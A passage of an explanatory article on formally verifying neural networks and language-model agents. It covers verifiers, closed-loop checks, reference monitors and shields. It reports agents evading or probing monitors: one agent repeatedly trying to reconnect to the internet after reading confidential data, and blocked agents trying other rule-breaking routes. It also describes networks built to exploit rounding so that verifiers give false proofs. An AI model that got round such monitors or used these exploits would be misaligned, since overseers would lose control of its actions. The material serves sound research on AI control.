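The Simula result also applies only to a particular prompt. In their study of generated text, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in the opening words with near-synonyms and measured how often the models went on to write male terms. Male terms were much more probable after "athlete" and "champ" than after "contestant" and "jock". A developer who rewords a prompt template therefore creates a new policy that the old proof doesn't cover, and so does one who changes the parser or the model version.

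The remedy is to freeze all three and repeat the check after every change. With a fast model and a 17-state task, the check takes seconds. But a provider can update a model without the customer's involvement, and Gross lists this as a threat to the reliability of experiments that use cloud services.

### When the prompt contains the whole history

The models in the Simula experiment had no memory. Each prompt described the current square but not how the agent got there, so sixteen squares needed at most sixteen prompts. Most deployed agents instead read a growing transcript. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents in which each prompt contained every earlier message and tool result.

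With a memory, each different history is a different prompt. If a model can use 100,000 different tokens and reads prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each position. The number of prompts is:

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

A language model with a limited context can read only a finite number of different texts, so in principle it is a finite-state system. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit into its context. The paper builds the complete chain for a toy model that reads up to three digits, each 0 or 1. This chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the paper puts the number of possible transitions at about 10^9,632.

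An agent in a particular job will meet only a small fraction of these prompts, but that fraction can still be far too large to query. The Frozen Lake policy that always answers UP visits only four squares, but after 30 moves there are about 2.5 trillion possible records of the squares it has visited. If the prompt included that record, we would have to query the model about each one to know its next move in every case. At Mistral's speed in the experiment, about eight prompts a second, this would take 10,000 years.

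### When different histories can share a state

Most of those 2.5 trillion records differ in ways that should not matter, since the best move depends only on the agent's current square. We could check the system easily if we could treat all the histories that end on the same square as one state. An exact merger of two histories requires that:

- the policy chooses the same action after both, or the same mix of actions if it is random
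- the environment responds in the same way after both
- if the same thing happens next in both cases, the two longer histories can also share a state
- the histories agree on whether anything bad has already happened.

The game's rules guarantee everything on this list except the policy's choice. A language model that reads the record might move differently after a long run of bad luck. In the shop example, the software around the agent treats two customers alike if both have passed verification and received one refund. But if one asked a polite question and the other invented a story about a promised payment, the model may issue a second refund to only one of them.

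Histories that mean the same thing to a human reader are not safe to merge either. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature zero. The model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the "Let me search" run, it looked in a single file, later put the new code in the wrong place, and failed. In the "Let me check" run, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

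The most reliable way to justify merging different histories into one state is to withhold them from the model. The enclosing software can discard the transcript after each step and build the next prompt from a short record with a fixed format. Histories that lead to the same record then produce identical prompts, so the model gives identical answers if it is served deterministically. The Simula team's taxi prompt, for example, contained only the taxi's position and fuel level, so the model could not respond to anything about the passengers.

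That example also shows the drawback, because a taxi driver who knows nothing about the passengers cannot do the whole job. The record must also stay small. If the agent can add a note of just 50 tokens for later use, the number of possible records rises to at least 10^250, which is again too many to check.

A developer can keep the full transcript and still merge histories by treating every permitted action as possible after each history, as in the refund agent's sixteen-state model. The proof then cannot use anything we know about how the language model behaves.

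Testing the model on many histories from the same group is a weaker justification. The tests can find two histories that lead to different actions, but they can't prove that every history in the group leads to the same one. A proof would have to cover the whole group at once, which researchers can do for some much smaller neural networks whose inputs are ranges of numbers.

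## Can a neural network be checked on every possible input?

A network that helps aircraft avoid collisions might take five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. These numbers vary continuously, so there are infinitely many inputs, too many to try one at a time. A **verifier**, a program that proves properties of neural networks, can still check them all because the network's calculation splits into a finite number of simple cases.

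### Units that are on or off

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The easiest function to verify is the **ReLU** (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The unit is on when the total is positive and off when it is negative.

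If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. Checking whether any input in a given range pushes the output above a limit would then be a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. A network with n units has at most 2^n combinations of on and off, so the infinitely many inputs fall into finitely many linear cases. With 300 units there can be up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a verifier has to settle most of them without checking each one individually.

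### A network with two units

Suppose a network has two units and one input x, between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

**Bound propagation** starts from the range of inputs and calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Each unit's result lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper end of this range is above the limit, so we haven't yet proved that y stays within it. The range is an over-approximation because it treats the units as if both could reach 1 at once.

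**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. We split on whether the first unit is on:

- **On:** x is between 0 and 1, so the first unit gives between 0 and 1. The second receives −x, which is never positive, and gives 0. So y is between 0 and 1.
- **Off:** x is between −1 and 0, so the first unit gives 0 and the second gives between 0 and 1. Again, y is between 0 and 1.

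The property therefore holds for every input. Splitting on one unit also settled the other, so we examined two cases and not four.

A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. A **relaxation** replaces the bend in the ReLU function with straight lines that enclose it. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, which gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x cancels out because the relaxation tracks that both units depend on it. The best verifiers combine these methods: they compute relaxed bounds, split wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat. The result is a proof provided that each simplified operation over-approximates the real one (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026).

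### Aircraft collision avoidance in 2017

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. They tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers as input and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

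Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could lie between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties with a verifier of the same name. Two of them state that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks it checked. A third concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks in about 110 hours, using 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

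Reluplex showed that one property failed by finding an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. This confirmed a problem that engineers had seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the property itself was wrong.

### Why no method is fast on every network

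Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is **NP-complete**. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, here by running the network on an input that supposedly breaks the rule. But nobody knows a method that finds such answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of conditions such as "a or b or c must be true", and the task is to satisfy all of them at once. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test a condition:

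1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its three statements is true, and 0 if none is. If a puzzle has 50 conditions, a network that adds up their results can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are known to be NP-complete.

In the worst case, each extra unit can double the work, but trained networks are usually much easier to check. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the rest. However, a developer can't tell from a network's size whether a check will finish, and if it runs out of time, the developer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

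### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers at the annual VNN-COMP competition, where each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 16 sets of tasks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in this track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Almost a third of the tasks involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Excluding these, the tool settled 91%.

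| Task set | Parameters per network | What the verifier must show | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing doesn't change the class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the class | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |
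| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same, for one pixel up to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The time limit for each ACAS Xu task was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The table also shows that the number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The tool settled every task on a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

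These percentages depend heavily on which tasks were chosen. The vision transformer set excluded images that a simple method could already verify. Another set, on which α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 tasks, deliberately favoured difficult ones. Its creator had first run 60,000 checks on the same six image classifiers, and only 5% were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. A tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 vision transformer tasks, and it received full marks because the rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The task set excluded images with known violations, so it was unlikely to expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

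The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a second program can check, as IC3 does with its invariants. Such proofs matter more as AI systems start writing verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks without a wrong answer, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Near one input, or over all inputs

Most of the image tasks test **local robustness**. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same whenever each number in the input changes by at most a small amount, δ. A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all close to one example, and the proof doesn't show that the network's answer for that example is right.

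The region around one example is a tiny part of the input space. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by up to 2/255 of its full range, the region covers at most (4/255)^3,072 of all possible images, or about one part in 10^5,543. The remaining images are mostly meaningless noise, but they include almost every photograph anyone will ever take.

Developers therefore report how often the proof succeeds on a set of test images. One classifier in VNN-COMP named the right object in 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66% of all test images that the answer would stay right under changes of up to 2/255. When the developer trained the same type of network to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. The results suggest how the classifiers will perform on similar images, but the proofs cover only the tested regions.

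The ACAS Xu properties cover much more than proofs about image networks do, because an ACAS Xu network's five inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "directly ahead and closing" as a range of distances, angles and speeds, and the proof then covers every such encounter. Nobody can write a formula that picks out all pictures of a pedestrian, so proofs about image networks cover small changes to example pictures.

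The same problem arises with language. VNN-COMP includes sentence classifiers that, for example, recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier works on 30 of those numbers. For each test sentence, researchers generated rephrasings and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. In 662 of the 1,080 verification tasks, the classifier gave the wrong answer somewhere in the box. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside it.

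**Global robustness** requires a network to give similar outputs for similar inputs across all possible inputs, though those outputs can still be consistently wrong. Katz and colleagues checked this by running two copies of a network side by side, which doubles the number of units, and succeeded only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is a recent attempt to check it more efficiently.

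### When the network steers a machine

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice. They don't show that aircraft following the advice will stay apart, because every turn changes the distances and angles that the network receives next. **Closed-loop verification** checks the network together with the machine it steers:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Enclose every output that the network can give for those states.
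3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine can enter before the network next acts.
4. Check that none of these is bad, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Each enclosure includes some states that cannot occur, and the next round starts from those as well, so the error can grow. Suppose a car's position x is up to 1 metre to the left or right of the centre of its lane, and at each step the network changes x by −x/2, which halves the distance. If the verifier does not track how the correction depends on x, it adds a correction of up to 0.5 metres in either direction to a position up to 1 metre from the centre, so its bound grows to 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the bound is 58 metres, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

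Verifiers limit this growth by tracking how quantities depend on each other. A **zonotope**, for example, describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so x and −x/2 add up to exactly x/2. Curved functions still add some error at every step. Some tools also split the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools were applied to 12 problems in the ARCH-COMP competition's category for neural controllers. In one, a car's cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 units and acts every tenth of a second, so the verifier has to follow 50 control steps. The starting gap can be anywhere from 79 to 100 metres, but each car's starting speed is fixed to within 0.2 metres per second. Another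 problem is to determine whether a small vehicle steered by a network with 500 units reaches its target within ten seconds.

The tools have become faster. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times, and JuliaReach, one of the tools, sped up again on some problems in 2026. However, that year's 12 problems were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues state that verification still can't handle the very large networks used in many real applications. One of the four tools, immrax, also treats every controller as if it reacted continuously, so its proof about the cruise control applies to a slightly different car from the one whose controller updates ten times a second.

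Proving an inductive invariant avoids the accumulation of error because the proof covers only a single step. One VNN-COMP task set, Cersyve, combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned description of the safe states into one network. The verifier checks whether, for every state within fixed limits, the described states are safe and no step leads out of them. The best tools settled all 12 tasks, proving six and finding violations in the other six, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

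### Exact proofs about programs that round

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how rounding can invalidate the guarantee and shows how to construct images that exploit the rounding errors.

An attacker can also build the difference into the network. Suppose one unit adds x, 10^20, −10^20 and −x, in that order. The exact sum is always 0, so a verifier can prove that this unit never activates anything connected to it. When a computer does the sum with x = 0.1, the first addition loses the 0.1 and the total is −0.1. A later unit can amplify this error to trigger any behaviour the attacker wants.

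Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the deployed calculation and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the team tested reached wrong conclusions about these networks. Some of the verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but that only makes their bounds reliable for the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the output of the deployed network takes much more computing power.

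For a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only if the output is very close to the limit. VNN-COMP made a rule for such cases in 2026. If a counterexample breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, both the tool that found it and any tool that proved the property get full points. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict in these cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

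A developer can reduce the risk by proving the property with a margin, for example that y stays below 1.4 when the limit is 1.5. The developer can also use a **quantised network**, which stores its numbers less precisely and can run entirely on whole numbers, so that the order of addition no longer matters. Quantising changes the network slightly, so the developer must either verify the quantised version or prove a limit on how much it differs from the original.

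### How far this reaches into transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply computed numbers by one another as well as by fixed weights. They also use softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If two shares each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, simple interval bounds put their total anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, although it is always 1. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids this error by describing all the shares in terms of the same unknowns.

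Understanding how a transformer works can make a proof of its performance much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of ten, there are about 10^18 lists, too many to try. But if researchers find that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, a proof can bound how strongly each possible number competes with each possible maximum, which takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons.

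*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation of the model into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher minimum and a shorter proof. The main obstacle is that every explanation leaves some small effects unexplained, and the proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once. In a model with many layers, the guarantee could then be too weak to be useful. A minimum accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety, since a model that is right on 99.9% of inputs can still do something unacceptable on the rest.

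The transformers in that experiment had a single layer with attention only. In 2026, several teams worked on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters:

- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a simple program and proved several properties of the result over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.
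- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same under minute changes to the numbers that represent a text. At one setting, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but testing had contradicted some of the certificates issued at that safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the contradictions and lowered the share to 40%. Since tests guided the choice of factor, these certificates are weaker than a proof.
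- Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded how far simplified stand-ins for parts of GPT-2 can depart from the originals. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

Even a perfect verifier could not prove GPT-2 robust to rewording in general, because rewording often changes its predictions. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, the predicted next token changed in 21% of cases.

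GPT-3, released a year after GPT-2, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the version of GPT-2 in these experiments. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as a current challenge, along with the limited range of properties that verifiers can express. A safety argument for a frontier language model would need a bound on what the model can write in response to any text it might receive. No existing method comes close to providing one, so a proof about an agent built on such a model has to rely on the software around it.

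## Can the proof allow the learned component to do anything?

We can avoid predicting what a language model will do by assuming that it might do anything. The proof then has to show that the system stays safe whatever the model writes and whenever it writes it. The eight-state search of the refund agent worked this way, because it followed every action the shop's software allowed and ignored how the model would choose among them. A short theorem extends this approach to systems with far too many states to search.

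### A theorem about every policy

The theorem concerns systems with a **reference monitor**, a check that every action must pass before it takes effect and that the learned component cannot alter. In the refund agent, this is the code that allows a refund only after verification and only below the limit. If the monitor blocks an action, the state stays the same.

Let I be a set of states that contains no bad state, and suppose that:

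1. The system starts in a state in I.
2. From every state in I, every action that the monitor permits leads only to states in I.

Then no policy can take the system out of I, so the system never reaches a bad state.

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. Before the first request, the system is in I by condition 1. Now suppose it is in I after n requests and the policy makes another. If the monitor blocks the request, the state doesn't change. If the monitor permits it, the next state is in I by condition 2. In both cases the system is still in I after n + 1 requests, so it is in I after any number of requests.

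I is an inductive invariant, like the condition on the robot's coordinates, except that only the steps the monitor permits have to preserve it. Neither condition depends on the policy. The policy can be random, remember the whole conversation, or know the monitor's rules and look for a way around them. Rewording the prompt, raising the temperature or updating the model replaces one policy with another, and the proof covers both. The proof also holds even though a language model has some tiny chance of requesting any action.

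The word "only" in condition 2 means that when an action has several possible results, such as a payment that may succeed or fail, every possible result must be in I. The results of changes the agent doesn't cause, such as a customer's verification expiring, must also be in I. We can treat these changes as extra actions that the monitor can't block.

Some researchers now define agents in a way that suits such proofs. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a set of states, a function that turns the current state into a prompt, and a function that computes the next state from the current one and the model's answer. Its results depend only on which prompts and answers are possible, not on how the model chooses an answer. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts the model's outputs, human decisions, random numbers,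 clock times and the order in which several agents act into one arbitrary sequence. A proof that holds for every such sequence covers mistakes by human staff as well as by the model.

### The refund agent without a search

For the refund agent, let I contain every state with at most two refunds, and with no refunds at all unless the agent has verified the customer. The starting state has no refunds, so it is in I. That leaves three actions to check:

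- **Verify** doesn't change the number of refunds, and it can only help with the rule about verification.
- **Escalate** changes neither the number of refunds nor the verification.
- **Refund** needs the monitor's permission, which requires a verified customer and fewer than two refunds. Afterwards the customer is still verified and there are at most two refunds.

The proof would not get longer if the limit were two million refunds or if the state included the full conversation transcript. The transcript was the main obstacle to querying the model in every state, but the monitor here doesn't use it, so the proof can leave it out.

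A customer who invents a story about a promised payment may well persuade the model to request a third refund. The monitor still blocks the request, because it checks only the refund count. This protects the shop only if the count is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

### Asking a solver about each action

The programmer of the refund agent wrote the monitor's conditions by hand, so we had to check that they keep the system in I. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that makes this check itself each time the agent requests an action. The agent must write its request in a fixed format, which an ordinary program translates into a formula. A solver then checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules together, and the monitor blocks the action if it isn't. The permitted actions therefore satisfy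 condition 2, as long as each action does what its formula describes.

One of their examples is an agent that transfers money. The state records the total sent so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level, which start at 0, 500 and 1. There are two rules:

- The total never exceeds the limit.
- The limit can differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10.

Suppose the agent tries to send 600 in three transfers of 200. The first two bring the total to 400, and the monitor blocks the third because it would bring the total to 600, which is above the limit. If the agent tries to raise the limit first, the monitor blocks that too, because the privilege level is only 1.

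Wu and colleagues tried this monitor with six language models. It made no mistakes with five of them, and the sixth produced no valid actions to judge. With four of those five, a simpler monitor that judged each action on its own was right only half the time, because it couldn't add up the small transfers. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and took about 15 seconds per decision. The solver took less than a millisecond, not counting the translation of the request. Wu and colleagues designed these small experiments to illustrate the method. The guarantee comes from their proof, which follows the same steps as the one above.

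That guarantee covers exactly what the rules specify. Neither of the two actions changes the privilege level, so the level stays at 1, the limit stays at 500, and the agent can never send more than 500. If a developer adds an action that raises the privilege level, both rules still hold in every state, but the agent can raise its level, then raise the limit, and then send any amount.

Wu and colleagues' monitor uses the solver to check whether an action is consistent with the rules, which is enough when each action has exactly one result. But suppose the bank adds a fee of between 0 and 5 to each transfer. The monitor would permit a transfer of 498, because it is consistent with the rules if the fee is 2 or less. A fee of 5, however, would bring the total to 503, over the limit of 500. When an action can have several results, the monitor should permit it only if the solver proves that none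 of them breaks a rule.

In their other scenario, an employee tells an agent to move confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. The agent can switch between the two networks but can read the data only on the internal one. Once the agent reads the data, the monitor marks the session, which can then never connect to the internet. The agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, read the data in the sixth of twelve rounds and spent the remaining rounds trying to get back online. It finally described its position as a "catch-22" and stopped. Like the cash machine's record of a PIN, the mark stores the only fact about the past needed to enforce the rule.

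### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Blocking a refund leaves the shop as it was, but a car keeps moving when a monitor blocks its controller's action, so the monitor must also make sure that a safe action is always available. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a monitor a **shield**. It can limit the learned policy to safe actions or replace an unsafe action that the policy chooses. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shield makes an agent turn right when the agent's own choice would lead to a collision.

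Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. At each step the controller can raise the speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and the car then moves forward as many squares as its new speed. The car is at speed 2 and 5 squares from the wall. If it accelerates to 3, it ends up 2 squares away. Braking to 2 then brings it right up to the wall, and on the next step it crashes even if it brakes to 1. The crash became unavoidable when the car accelerated, so a monitor that blocks only immediate crashes would act too late.

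A car at speed v that brakes at every step still travels this many squares before it stops:

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

Let I contain every state in which the distance to the wall is at least this long. The shield permits an action only if the next state is in I. In the example, it blocks the acceleration because a car at speed 3 needs 3 squares to stop and would have only 2. It lets the car keep its speed or brake. A moving car in I can brake without leaving I, and a stationary car can stay where it is, so the controller always has a permitted action.

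In more complex cases, a program can find I automatically. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the task as a game between the controller and its environment. A state is safe if, starting there, the controller can stay out of bad states forever, whatever the environment does. To find these states, the program starts with all the states that aren't bad. It removes each state where every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until none are left to remove. The result is the largest set that can serve as I, so the shield restricts the learned policy no more than a guarantee requires. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield treats the policy as a black box and intervenes only if the system would otherwise go on to violate its specification.

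A shield doesn't have to make a policy worse at its task. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), agents with a shield always did at least as well as agents without one, and in most cases the shield also improved their learning. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that a shield requires a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Building a shield for the car, for example, requires knowing how well the brakes work.

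### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many developers use workflow diagrams, which limit an agent in the same way a monitor does. A program can check these diagrams before the agent runs. *Agentproof* treats every arrow in a diagram as a path the agent might take, even where a language model chooses between several arrows, so if the check finds no violation, the result holds for every choice the model could make.

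To test whether an agent can make a payment without human approval, the tool deletes all the approval steps from the diagram and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the payment step, some route avoids approval. For rules about the order of events, the tool combines each step with a small record of what has happened so far and searches the combinations. In one workflow, this search showed that nobody reviewed an email after the agent drafted it. Ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed the fault.

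The defects the tool found in its 18 sample workflows don't show how common such defects are in practice, because the tool's developers wrote the workflows and deliberately included typical mistakes. The workflows were also small, with 5 to 12 steps each.

A pass can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The standard approval check only looks for an approval step anywhere in the diagram, and developers have to request the stronger check that deletes the approval steps. For one popular framework, the tool recognises approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would count a step called "humanize_text" as human approval.

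*AgentVerify* (2026) applies the same idea to the software that runs an agent. It models this software as a machine with about 120 states and treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning a source that could return any answer. It provides 23 templates for safety rules, such as a rule that the agent must never delete something and then send an email. A model checker could test such rules on every path through the machine.

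The published experiments only looked for violations in recorded runs of 15 invented scenarios, which is easier. Each run is a single path, so these experiments are a form of testing. The best method was 87% accurate, compared with 80% for simple checks before and after each action, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version that monitored the agent as it ran scored only 7%, because it tracked events for a limited number of steps and many violations took longer. The refund count and the mark on the session don't expire, so the monitors that use them don't have this weakness.

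One template requires that the agent never give a deceptive answer. The surrounding software has no variable that records whether an answer is deceptive, so a person or a program has to judge the text, and the proof can be no more reliable than that judgment.

### Plans that the agent makes as it goes

A fixed diagram doesn't suit an agent that decides its next steps while it works. Dantas and colleagues point out that checks before deployment need a finite workflow written in advance, while most deployed agents plan as they go. Some frameworks also let an agent change its own diagram during a run. The earlier check then no longer applies, and the tool has to check the new diagram.

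A reference monitor checks one action at a time and doesn't need access to the plan. If it satisfies condition 2, these checks are enough to protect the whole run, because no sequence of permitted actions leads out of I, including sequences nobody has thought of. Dantas and colleagues write that monitors which check actions during a run give guarantees only for single steps or short periods. That is true of a monitor that fails condition 2 by blocking only immediate crashes, because it can permit an action that makes a later crash unavoidable.

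The actions still need to have known effects. A developer can let an agent call ten tools in any order without changing the proof, but adding an eleventh requires a new check of condition 2.

### Harmless behaviour that the monitor blocks

The proof can't rely on the model's judgment, so the monitor has to block any action that the state doesn't show to be safe. The refund agent can't give three refunds to a customer who bought three faulty items. The agent on the company network can't go online to look up a train timetable once it has read a confidential file, even if it wouldn't leak anything.

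A developer can reduce this problem by recording more in the state. If the shop's software counted the faulty items in each order, the monitor could permit one refund per faulty item. This works less well when safety depends on the meaning of a text. If the monitor permits the agent to send emails, the proof has to cover any email the agent might send, including one containing another customer's password. The monitor can limit who receives the emails, or the software can keep passwords away from the model. But the monitor can't permit only polite and accurate emails unless it can reliably recognise them.

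Wu and colleagues conclude that their method works better for protecting a short list of absolute rights than for enforcing broad business rules. A payment limit or a ban on deleting records belongs in the first group, but a rule that the agent must treat customers fairly doesn't.

The proof also can't show that the agent will finish its task, because it holds even for a policy that does nothing. A monitor that blocks every action satisfies the theorem too, with the starting state as the only member of I. A developer therefore needs separate evidence, usually from tests, that the agent is useful with the monitor in place.

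### The verifier tax

One much-cited experiment suggests that blocking individual actions does little to help agents complete their tasks safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In some runs, a verifier checked each action against the company's rules before it took effect, and if the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again.

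For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier stopped 94% of the actions that broke the rules. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. Blocked agents often tried other routes that also broke the rules, or got stuck. Sah and colleagues call the extra work caused by the checks the "verifier tax". The agents with a verifier, which also planned each step before acting, processed 2 to 2.8 times as much text as the simplest agents.

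The table compares the simplest agents with agents whose verifier knew the company's rules.

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
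| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier didn't cause the low rates of safe completion, because the rates were as low or lower without it. These models completed fewer than a third of the tasks, safely or not, and except for GLM-4-9B in the shop, they broke a rule in most of the tasks they completed. The verifier also hardly changed the number of completed tasks. The experiment therefore shows that this verifier failed to make weak agents safe, but it doesn't show that blocking made capable agents useless.

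It also wasn't a test of the kind of monitor in the theorem. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with instructions to look for violations, so it could miss them. A separate audit found broken rules in more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations in the shop, averaged over all the set-ups, so the 94% figure for blocked actions probably counts only violations that the verifier could recognise. In rare cases, the verifier rejected three attempts in a row and the software let the third through, which a reference monitor would never do.

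Nobody has repeated the experiment. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", their lowest rating, which means further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. Sah and colleagues used two models, both far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and leave open whether much larger models would show the same pattern.

Even these models sometimes recovered. In one airline conversation, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The verifier rejected the change and gave the reason. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task within the rules. An agent can learn more when a refusal includes the rule the agent broke and the step it should take first.

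Another remedy is to steer the agent towards a permitted action before it finishes writing a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which does this by using a solver while the model writes its request. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 84% to 100%, and the task completion score rose from 66% to 71%. This suggests that strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although the result comes from a single study.

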